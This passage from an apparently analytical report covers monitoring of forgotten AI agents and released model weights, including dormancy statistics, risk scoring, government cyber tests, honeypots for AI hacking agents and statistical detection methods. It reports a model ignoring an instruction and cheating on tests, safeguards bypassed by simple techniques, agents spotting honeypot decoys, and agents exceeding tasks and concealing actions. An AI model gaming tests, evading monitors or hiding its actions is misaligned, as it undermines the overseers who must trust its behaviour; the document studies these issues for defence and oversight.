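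Arrakis found that about a quarter of dormant agents would start on an unsigned request from outside the company. If it counted agents as dormant after 60 days, roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents were idle and could be started by an outsider in this way. Their stored credentials would work as soon as they started. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expire and are stored in the agent's own configuration.

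Some of the idle agents may be doing what their owners want. An agent that runs once a quarter goes about 91 days between runs, so a 60-day threshold would wrongly count it as dormant for about a third of the year. The 180-day figure is safer to quote because it avoids this error, except for agents that run once or twice a year. A threshold tied to each agent's schedule, such as two missed runs, would be better than either.

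Arrakis has a commercial interest in these numbers because, according to CTech, it raised $8 million to build a platform for monitoring and governing companies' AI agents. Its customers are also not a random sample. They may have bought the product because they had lost track of their agents, and a few large firms could account for most of the total.

Other figures are consistent with this but come from companies with similar interests. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January and found that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, while only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The survey also counts organisations, so it does not measure what share of agents are dormant. Token Security's own data comes closer to measuring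 this. It found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had active access.

Researchers described as independent scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents, and Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that nearly every one could be taken over by a single hostile document. This assessment covers how vulnerable agents are, not how many lie idle. Every public dormancy rate appears to come from a source with a product to sell. It seems safe to conclude that many firms have forgotten agents with working access, but the 76% figure should not be treated as an estimate for companies in general.

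### Why multiplying scores can mislead

After collecting indicators, an organisation has to decide which system to deal with first. Token Security suggests the formula "AI Agent Risk = Access × Autonomy". A more common formula multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25.

These ratings are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating and so a higher overall risk. But the small leak adds up to 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much fuel.

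The same reversal can happen with agents. Suppose a likelihood of 1% to 10% a year scores 2 and a likelihood of 10% to 50% scores 3, while a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 scores 3 and a loss of $100,000 to $1 million scores 4. An agent with a 9% chance a year of causing a $900,000 loss scores 2 × 4 = 8, and its expected loss is $81,000 a year. An agent with a 12% chance a year of causing a $12,000 loss scores 3 × 3 = 9, and its expected loss is $1,440 a year. The second agent ranks higher even though the first agent's expected loss is about 56 times as large.

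Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the connection between them. An attacker who finds a hundred dormant agents will try the ones with the widest access, so the agents that could do the most harm are also more likely to be attacked. Separate scores for likelihood and severity don't reflect this unless the person scoring accounts for it.

Multiplying probability by loss is sound when both are real figures, but an outsider rarely has either for a system without an operator. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu accept that scoring can still help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. Wolters Kluwer suggests that time spent debating whether a likelihood is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping out possible accidents and checking whether the controls that should prevent them work.

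A short set of rules can apply that advice. Each system goes under the first rule that fits it:

1. Act today if the system is harming people, or if people rely on it for decisions that could injure them and nobody checks its answers.
2. Act this week if it holds access that could do serious damage and someone other than its owner could start or steer it.
3. Review it within a month if it holds such access but only its owner can start it, or if it can copy itself or pay its own way.
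4. Otherwise, record it and check again in six months.

A question that nobody can answer yet counts as a yes until somebody finds out. At first, this will put too many systems in the top two classes. But moving a system to a lower class takes one fact, such as proof that strangers can't trigger it, and doesn't require arguing over a number.

### Three invented systems

A payroll agent last ran 200 days ago, and the employee who built it has left. A hobby agent writes crossword clues day and night on a home computer, which also hosts the web page that displays them. The agent's owner has forgotten it. A medical triage tool tells patients how urgently they need care, but the company behind it has dissolved and the clinic that commissioned it has closed. About 40 people a day still find the tool through search engines.

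| | Payroll agent | Crossword agent | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access still held | Can change employees' bank details | None | None |
| Capability | Can edit payroll records | Writes clues | Gives convincing medical advice |
| Ability to persist | The firm pays its bill automatically | Runs while the computer is on | Hosting prepaid for 14 months |
| Change in behaviour | None | None | None |
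| Harm already done | None known | None known | None known |
| What has changed around it | Its web address for starting it has leaked | Nothing | The emergency unit it recommends closed in June |
| Rule | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The triage tool poses the greatest risk because no clinician reviews its answers, and some of them now send people with chest pain to a locked building, even though the answers haven't changed since last year. The payroll agent ranks second because a stranger could start it and might redirect salaries. The crossword agent poses the least risk, although it is by far the most active of the three.

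Multiplying likelihood by severity would obscure that order. Someone who judges likelihood by activity might give the payroll agent 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the crossword agent 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, so both would score 5. Changed behaviour and known harm wouldn't separate the three systems either, because all three have the same entries in those two rows.

The ranking should change with the facts. If the firm blocks requests from outside, the payroll agent moves down to the third rule until somebody removes its credentials. If the agent starts one night and changes a bank account, it moves up to the first rule, where the triage tool already is. If the visitor records show that patients have stopped using the triage tool, the tool moves down to the fourth rule.

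### Indicators that work without an operator

An indicator is usable after the operator has gone only if someone outside can measure it. Anyone can send the triage tool a fixed list of symptoms and compare the answers with current medical advice. The payroll agent's access is much harder to observe. The payroll service can see that the login still works, but a researcher who found the password and tried it might be breaking the law, so measuring this indicator depends on the payroll service's cooperation.

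The indicator also has to keep working when the agent moves to a new host, so traffic from one rented server is a poor choice. A wallet address, a credential or a distinctive set of answers can stay the same after the move. These can change too, for example if the agent opens a new wallet, so it is safer to track two indicators that are unlikely to change together.

Finally, someone must be responsible for responding by a deadline. For example, a regional health authority could have its duty officer send the triage tool the same 20 cases every Monday, including several emergencies. If the tool directs even one emergency to a closed unit or tells the patient to wait, the officer contacts the hosting company that day. Whether the company must then take the tool offline is a legal matter. The instructions should assign the task to the post of duty officer, with a deputy, because a named individual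 will eventually leave, as the payroll agent's builder did.

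## Watching released weights that cannot be recalled

If the triage tool sends a patient to a closed unit, the duty officer can call the one company that hosts it. When a model's weights have been released, no single company hosts every copy. Private copies remain after the publisher deletes its download page, and the publisher is not notified when someone loads one.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces one part of this copying, the spread of models that people have deliberately altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers searched Hugging Face for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 such models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per model, compressed to fit on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the people who modify models also repackage them, so a copy is usually in an account that the modifier doesn't control. One account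 with 936 repackaged models has since disappeared from the site. 10a Labs writes that copies of them persist elsewhere but does not count them.

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. A company that publishes them gives up these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. Outsiders can still measure how far a model has spread and what it can do.

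### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face publishes download counts, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the cumulative total as its main measure of adoption. But download counts don't measure how many copies are running. A server that fetches a model again every morning adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloads the file once and installs it on 500 machines adds one. A cumulative total also never falls, so it cannot show whether anyone still uses a two-year-old model. Monthly figures are better for this, and Hugging Face supplied the report with monthly histories for six leading publishers, ending in July 2025.

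Growth rates can also be misleading when the starting number isn't given. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000% since January, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. That could describe a rise from 10,000 to 120,000 downloads or from 10 million to 120 million.

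People make derived models by training a published model further, merging it with another or compressing it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, using the parent named in each model's documentation. One IBM model has 146 descendants. If an uploader renames a model and leaves out its parent, that model and anything later built on it disappear from the original's tree. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four people had to read documentation to establish basic facts such as whether one model derived from another. The study found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original, where one missing link is enough to hide the ancestor.

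Counts of derived models can also be too high. 10a Labs counted entries rather than distinct sets of weights, so one model uploaded in five compressed formats would count as five. It had a language model sort 17,727 search results and did not measure how often the sorting was wrong. It also left out private collections and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. The true number of modified models could therefore be higher or lower than 3,471.

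These public counts no longer help once a company builds a model into a product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The committees learned about private use by requesting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Few researchers could get answers that way. The committees have a reason to stress the danger because they want American companies to offer an alternative to Chinese models, but a renamed model is equally hard to trace whichever country it comes from.

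### Requests and incidents

Inference providers can count requests. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, handled 97.5 million queries for DeepSeek V3.1 in the four weeks after its release, according to TechRepublic's report on CAISI's evaluation. That total could come from about 350,000 people each asking ten questions a day, or from about 700 agents each making 5,000 requests a day. It excludes requests sent directly to DeepSeek or to other providers, and all use of private copies.

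People planning a crime have good reason to avoid providers, which keep customer records and can close accounts. Avoiding them is hard with the largest released models, which few people can run themselves. But 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. Provider counts are therefore much less informative about small models.

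Incidents show a model in use. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such a case doesn't show that the model was necessary, since the attacker might have succeeded with another one. Incident counts also miss attacks where investigators never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

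Public software gives an earlier but weaker signal. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend a model with its refusals removed, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious in design. A program's stated purpose doesn't show that it caused harm, and someone serious about fraud may keep the code private. New programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in modified models and coincided with software that made such models easy to install, so ease of installation may predict use better than the number of models available. None of these counts estimates how many copies leave no trace, which is a separate statistical problem.

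### Testing the same file again

Anyone with suitable hardware can test released weights, even if the publisher has closed. The file also stays the same. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, can confirm that the weights a laboratory tests in 2028 are the ones it tested in 2026. With a hosted model, the company may have changed something between the two tests.

Released weights can become more capable in practice because people write better software around them, train them further or make more attempts with them. A useful re-test changes one of these at a time. The tester first repeats the old test with the old tools to check that the result is the same. The tester then gives the unchanged weights current tools, and after that more computing power. Finally, the tester trains a copy further and measures it again.

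The last step includes checking how well the model's safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to weaken them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing released models under malicious further training, because outsiders can alter them after release. A laboratory that runs this test has to keep the altered copy and the detailed method private, because sharing them would add to the danger being measured.

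Memorisation is a problem in any such test. The security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3, a released model from the Chinese company Z.ai, not to reproduce code from memory, but the model did so anyway. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code helped in about 80% of the successes Irregular examined. A test that counts only successes would therefore overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar software. Re-testing the model on software flaws discovered after its release can avoid this problem, because weights published in August cannot contain information about a flaw discovered in November. This does not work if someone has since trained the model on newer material.

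### How much a fixed model can improve

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both use the same 700-billion-parameter base model and that the company attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training, which makes the comparison between them unusually direct.

Outside tests support the claim that the gains are large. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks in an Anthropic test of taking control of a program, while GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. Four successes are few enough for luck to matter. But 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing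 attack code. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of ordinary programming, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

Someone who tested GLM-5.2 only in June would have missed how much the model could gain from further training within about two months. Z.ai did that training with its own methods and probably with far more computing power than most people who download a model have, so the gain is closer to an upper limit on what an amateur could achieve than to a typical result. The trend extends beyond Z.ai. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

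Evidence about better tools is thinner. The Israeli company A Security ran seven models inside its own system of four cooperating agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But because every model ran inside the same system, the published comparison doesn't show how much the system itself added. Measuring that would take a second set of runs without it.

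Making more attempts also raises an attacker's chance of success. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten runs. If its true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. However, one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI estimated that one long run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. When prices fall, more people can afford many attempts, even if the weights stay the same.

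### The NTIA proposal of 2024

In response to an executive order from President Biden, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a plan for monitoring released models on 30 July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against stated thresholds and act when a risk crossed one.

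NTIA proposed that each risk have at least one leading indicator, a threshold for it and a list of possible responses. The responses did not have to involve the weights. For example, if a model could help someone make a dangerous object, the government might restrict the materials. NTIA also warned against judging models by size alone. Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a model that needed attention, yet it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

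NTIA's most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and a model with public weights matching it. Since nobody can remove an ability from public weights, NTIA reasoned that restrictions work best before release. Tests of closed models would give the government advance notice of abilities that open models might later match. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

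President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but part of the plan continues. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This work covers much of what NTIA meant by collecting evidence, but it focuses on models from a rival country rather than released weights in general. The link between a threshold and a response seems to have been lost. For example, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 compares scores in detail but does not give a score at which either government would act.

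### What government tests have found

UK AISI tests hacking ability in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The second is a set of simulated networks, including the one Kimi K3 attacked. Breaking into that network completely takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute looks for the closed model that performs about as well as the released one and counts the months between their release dates.

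In *How Far Behind the Frontier*, UK AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses similar comparisons. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* report two further US estimates. In the table, the gaps for CAISI's tests come from the release dates of the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

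| Released model | Tester | Ability | Gap to leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All abilities tested | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Worse than a model 7 months older |
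| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All abilities tested | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five or eight months behind, depending on the test, so the gap is only a rough guide for planning. Sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI said Chinese models were falling further behind. The Decoder cited an independent index that showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. UK AISI found the gap narrowing, but it measured only hacking.

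The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot AI was planning to release the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

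The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes an attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the released models, so their scores are probably slightly too low. It plans to keep testing "leading" released models, which leaves open who will re-test a model once a newer one has overtaken it.

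### Whether monitoring is worthwhile without recall

The sceptical argument is that nobody can recall the copies, so a finding that they are dangerous comes too late to change anything. The evidence supports much of this. Measuring a model does not make existing copies less capable. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", and the Singapore Consensus describes some of the misuse as impossible to monitor.

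The harm a copy can do also depends on its targets, which can change. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on a test where Mythos Preview managed 56. The repairs defenders had made by then left GLM-5.3's users fewer flaws to exploit.

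Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think restricted release is safer. Its figure also counts flaws found, some of which may not have been repaired. But UK AISI, which sells no models, likewise treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. That time helps defenders more if they can act quickly. A software company may repair a flaw in a week, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace an old system will gain little from a four-month warning.

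Monitoring can also influence the next release, though the evidence is mixed. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the release, Fasano and colleagues could still get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. Two weeks was apparently not enough to fix the problem, or Z.ai accepted the remaining risk.

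Testing is hardest to justify for old models. An attacker who can download a better model has little reason to use last year's, so learning that the old one has improved changes little. The exceptions are small models, which run on hardware people already own, and models that companies have built into products and would find hard to replace. Recent downloads and new derivatives are imperfect measures, but they can show which old models people still build on and which deserve a yearly re-test. A re-test might find that a model on a laptop can now carry out an attack that used to require rented processors. Investigators could then no longer rely on compute providers' customer records to find the attacker, and the likely targets would need to be warned before the first break-in.

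## False alarms, missed signals and silence

A warning is useful only if the people who receive it act on it, and they soon stop acting if most warnings turn out wrong. When the danger is rare, most warnings will be wrong even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a hosting company checks 10 million connections, and 10 of them come from agents doing serious harm. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches about 10 real cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. People often ignore the base rate, which is how common the real cases are, and wrongly assume that an alarm from this detector is 99% likely to be right.

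Let *r* be the share of events that are real cases, *d* the share of real cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When real cases are this rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% would barely change the result, but cutting *f* to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

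Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from two break-ins. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged one harmless entry in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. He noted that security specialists had long recommended defeating a building's alarm during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. He assumed his figures rather than measuring them, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

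A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the hosting company runs another test on every flagged connection, and this test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 9 real cases and 10 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, though the second test misses about one real case that the first test caught.

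Two tests often make the same mistakes. A backup program that moves a lot of data at three in the morning may trigger both a test for unusual volume and a test for unusual timing. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the harmless connections that the first wrongly flagged, 2,000 false alarms remain instead of 10, and only about one alarm in 225 is real. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend using AI to sort and interpret security alerts. That AI could serve as a second test, but if it reads the same logs as the first detector, it may wrongly flag the same backup program.

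In the Loss of Control Observatory's search of X for scheming, both language models see the same screenshot, so a convincing forgery could pass both. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider a link to the conversation on the AI company's own site more reliable, because the user cannot doctor it. The second model kept 895 of 183,420 posts. If it wrongly kept 0.1% of the irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms. The researchers' check of 52 hand-picked posts could not have detected an error rate that low.

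### The honeypot trial

The honeypot that Reworr and Volkov ran for Palisade Research in 2024 shows how rare real cases can be. It used hidden messages to try to rule out scripts, then reply speed to try to rule out people. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8, or about one in a million, were classed as potential agents.

*Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the two researchers, gives a slightly lower total of attempts and says that seven of the eight passed only the first test. One visitor obeyed the hidden message but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was probably a person who had happened to comply. The second test ruled out this likely false alarm, which the first had missed.

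The speed test can also miss agents, because whoever runs an agent can add delays. Bollinger and colleagues therefore rate non-human pace as a weak sign. According to the post, delays would make mass hacking less efficient, and slow agents would still count as potential agents. But the post leaves measuring the accuracy of the two tests to future work, so the number of agents the tests missed is unknown.

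By December 2025, Reworr and Volkov's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, which had passed both tests. These figures count attempts rather than separate agents. The 14 potential detections came from only seven internet addresses, and six of the 14 came from two neighbouring addresses, so one persistent visitor could account for many of them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the honeypot had recorded over 21 million attempts by early 2026, still with 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents. It had therefore gone more than 4 million attempts without finding another agent. At the earlier rate of 14 in 16.6 million, a gap that long would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Counting each of the seven addresses once raises that to about 16%, so the gap may just be luck. Newer agents may also be ignoring the hidden messages, as agents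 did in later tests by Pasquini and colleagues.

It is unclear whether the honeypot is still running. One copy of the dashboard shows December 2025 as the current month. The higher total for early 2026 means counting continued after that copy stopped updating, but it doesn't show for how long.

Reworr has since worked with Pasquini on decoys that don't rely on hidden messages. Pasquini and colleagues expect any deception to lose its effect once it becomes public, so they had AI agents design new decoys, attack them and revise them. After each simulated attack, they asked the attacking agent whether it had suspected a honeypot. The finished decoys identified Grok 4.6 correctly in every run but Tencent's Hy3 in only 79%, so a count of attacks by model would understate Hy3's share.

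The original honeypot's low counts are a poor guide to late 2026. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) report that by late August, financially motivated and espionage groups were using ARTEX, an open-source attack program built on AI agents. Its developers had released it only in July.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect honeypots to produce almost no false alarms, because a decoy has no legitimate users and any contact with it is suspicious. This is true for detecting intruders, but false alarms are harder to avoid when identifying which intruders are AI agents. The base rate of agents in the Palisade trial was one in a million, so even a very small error rate would produce more false identifications than correct ones.

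### Detecting gradual change

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that attacking agents may keep their activity below the level that triggers an alarm. An alarm based on each week's activity alone can miss a small but lasting increase.

Suppose an observer counts the complaints about an agent each week. The baseline is 2 a week, and the observer fears a rise to 4. An alarm set at 7 complaints would go off by chance about once in four years. But it would stay silent if the next four counts were 3, 5, 4 and 6, even though every count is above the baseline.

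A cumulative sum combines the evidence from successive weeks. It starts at zero, and each week the observer adds a score based on that week's count, *x*:

score = *x* ln(4/2) − (4 − 2) = 0.693*x* − 2

The score measures how much better a rate of 4 explains the count than a rate of 2 does, assuming complaints arrive independently. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the count's probabilities at those two rates. A count of 3 or more raises the sum, and a lower count reduces it. If the sum falls below zero, the observer resets it to zero so a long quiet period cannot hide a later increase.

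| Week | Complaints | Score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.77 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.16 | 4.48 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off in the fourth week.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If nothing has changed, the average time between false alarms is at least *e*ʰ weeks, where *h* is the threshold. This minimum is about 55 weeks for a threshold of 4 and 403 weeks, or nearly eight years, for a threshold of 6. If the rate has risen to 4, the sum grows by about 0.77 a week on average, so a threshold of 6 delays the alarm by about two and a half weeks compared with a threshold of 4.

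For a single agent, one false alarm a year is probably acceptable. Someone watching 1,000 agents could get up to 18 false alarms a week with a threshold of 4, compared with two or three with a threshold of 6. Whether the longer delay is worth it depends on how much harm an agent could do in those two and a half weeks.

The method needs a baseline, which the observer has to estimate because the operator's may no longer be available. Eight weeks of counts averaging 2 a week have a standard error of 0.5, so the true rate could be from about 1 to 3. If it is 3 and the observer assumes 2, the sum tends to rise even though nothing has changed, and a false alarm will probably follow within months. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 takes about 50 weeks of counts.

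More data doesn't help if the agent's behaviour changed before anyone started counting. A baseline that updates automatically can also hide a slow change. An increase of 5% a month looks unremarkable each time but compounds to 80% in a year, so the observer should also keep comparing new counts with the original baseline.

Older records can sometimes fill the gap. The bicycle agent's code repository contains a dated copy of every price list, so anyone can check how many parts it listed each night before the programmer died in March. No public record shows how many emails it sent, so the observer could instead set a fixed limit, such as two a week to any one seller, which makes sense whatever the agent used to do.

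### When a search finds nothing

Finding no cases doesn't prove that there are none. If *n* independent checks all find nothing, the rule of three, a common rule of thumb, puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because if the rate were 3/*n*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* checks would be (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5%. An inspector who checks 1,000 agents and finds no harmful ones can say only that probably no more than 3 in 1,000 are harmful.

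This assumes that the inspector recognises every harmful agent. If the inspector recognises only a share *d* of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(*nd*). If *d* is 50%, up to 6 in 1,000 agents could be harmful, and if it is 10%, up to 30 in 1,000. If *d* might be zero, finding no harmful agents sets no upper limit on how many there are.

The checks also have to be independent. If 900 of the 1,000 agents are copies of one program, the inspector has learned a lot about that program but has checked only about a hundred different programs.

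Roh and colleagues added decoys to 30 web applications that ARTEX had compromised without them, and ARTEX then failed to break into any. They calculated that, with so small a sample, its true success rate against the protected applications could still be as high as 11.6%. The rule of three gives 10%, but they used a stricter interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

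By the rule of three, finding no new agents in more than 4 million attempts on the Palisade honeypot would limit their share to about 0.7 per million if the first test caught every agent. But the instruction that Pasquini and colleagues planted failed in all 30 runs, so by the same rule it might work on up to 10% of agents or on none. A 10% catch rate would raise the limit to about 7 per million, and at zero the honeypot would provide no information about how many agents visited. The comparison is rough because the honeypot's messages asked for something different.

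An agent may also recognise a decoy and leave before any test can catch it. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 19% of the time, rising to 97% when its instructions listed the clues to look for.

To measure a catch rate, researchers need cases they already know are real. Bollinger and colleagues found no confirmed incidents of AI systems beyond human control, so researchers have no such cases. They can use simulated cases instead, but only if these resemble what a real system would do.

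The lack of known cases also makes lists of milder incidents hard to interpret. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, but it did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. Agents may rarely do this, or the ones that succeed may not end up on lists.

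### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many cases both have missed. Suppose one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 6 appear on both. The second list contains 6 of the first list's 40 cases, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all cases, its 30 entries imply a total of 200:

40 × 30 / 6 = 200

Together, the lists contain 64 different cases, so about 136 would be on neither. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

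With so few shared cases, a small change in their number changes the estimate a lot. Four shared cases would imply a total of 300, and nine would imply 133. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other, which is often untrue of incident lists.

Two lists that both rely on news reports will tend to contain the same cases, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 400 incidents happened, but newspapers covered only 100 of them. Two lists of 40 and 30 cases drawn only from newspapers would share about 12 cases, and the formula would give 100. That matches the number of incidents in the news but leaves out the other 300.

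Other problems make the estimate too high. One list might concentrate on hospitals and the other on software companies, so they would share few cases even if each were nearly complete in its own field. The compilers might also describe the same incident so differently that nobody recognises the match. If four more of the 40 cases were on the second list under other names, the lists would share 10 cases, and the estimate would fall to 120. False entries also raise the estimate because they can't match anything. If 10 of the 40 cases never happened, the estimate should be 150.

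Both lists must also have had time to record cases from the period being compared. Public databases can be slow to add cases, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that even the EU AI Act's mandatory serious-incident reports have deadlines of 2 to 15 days. If an observer compares the lists too early, some cases that will eventually appear on both will be on only one.

The existing AI incident lists are probably too different for this method. The formula would turn the small overlap between the Observatory's cases and the AI Incident Database into a very large total, even though the database collects harmful incidents and many of the Observatory's cases involve no harm. Before applying the formula, someone would have to go through both lists and keep only the cases that meet a common definition.

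### What silence can mean

If the bicycle agent's nightly price list fails to appear, there are several possible explanations, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The hosting company deleted the server | The company confirms the deletion and has no backup |
| Dormant | The model account is empty, but the server still has the agent's files | The hourly status reports continue |
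| Moved | The agent now publishes from another account | Sellers still receive its emails, or a similar list appears elsewhere |
| Unobserved | The website changed its layout, and the observer's program can no longer read it | A person opens the page and finds the list |

A pause in activity doesn't always mean that a system has stopped. Someone who closed the case of the OpenAI agents on the German wiki after a quiet week in June would have missed their final edits in July.

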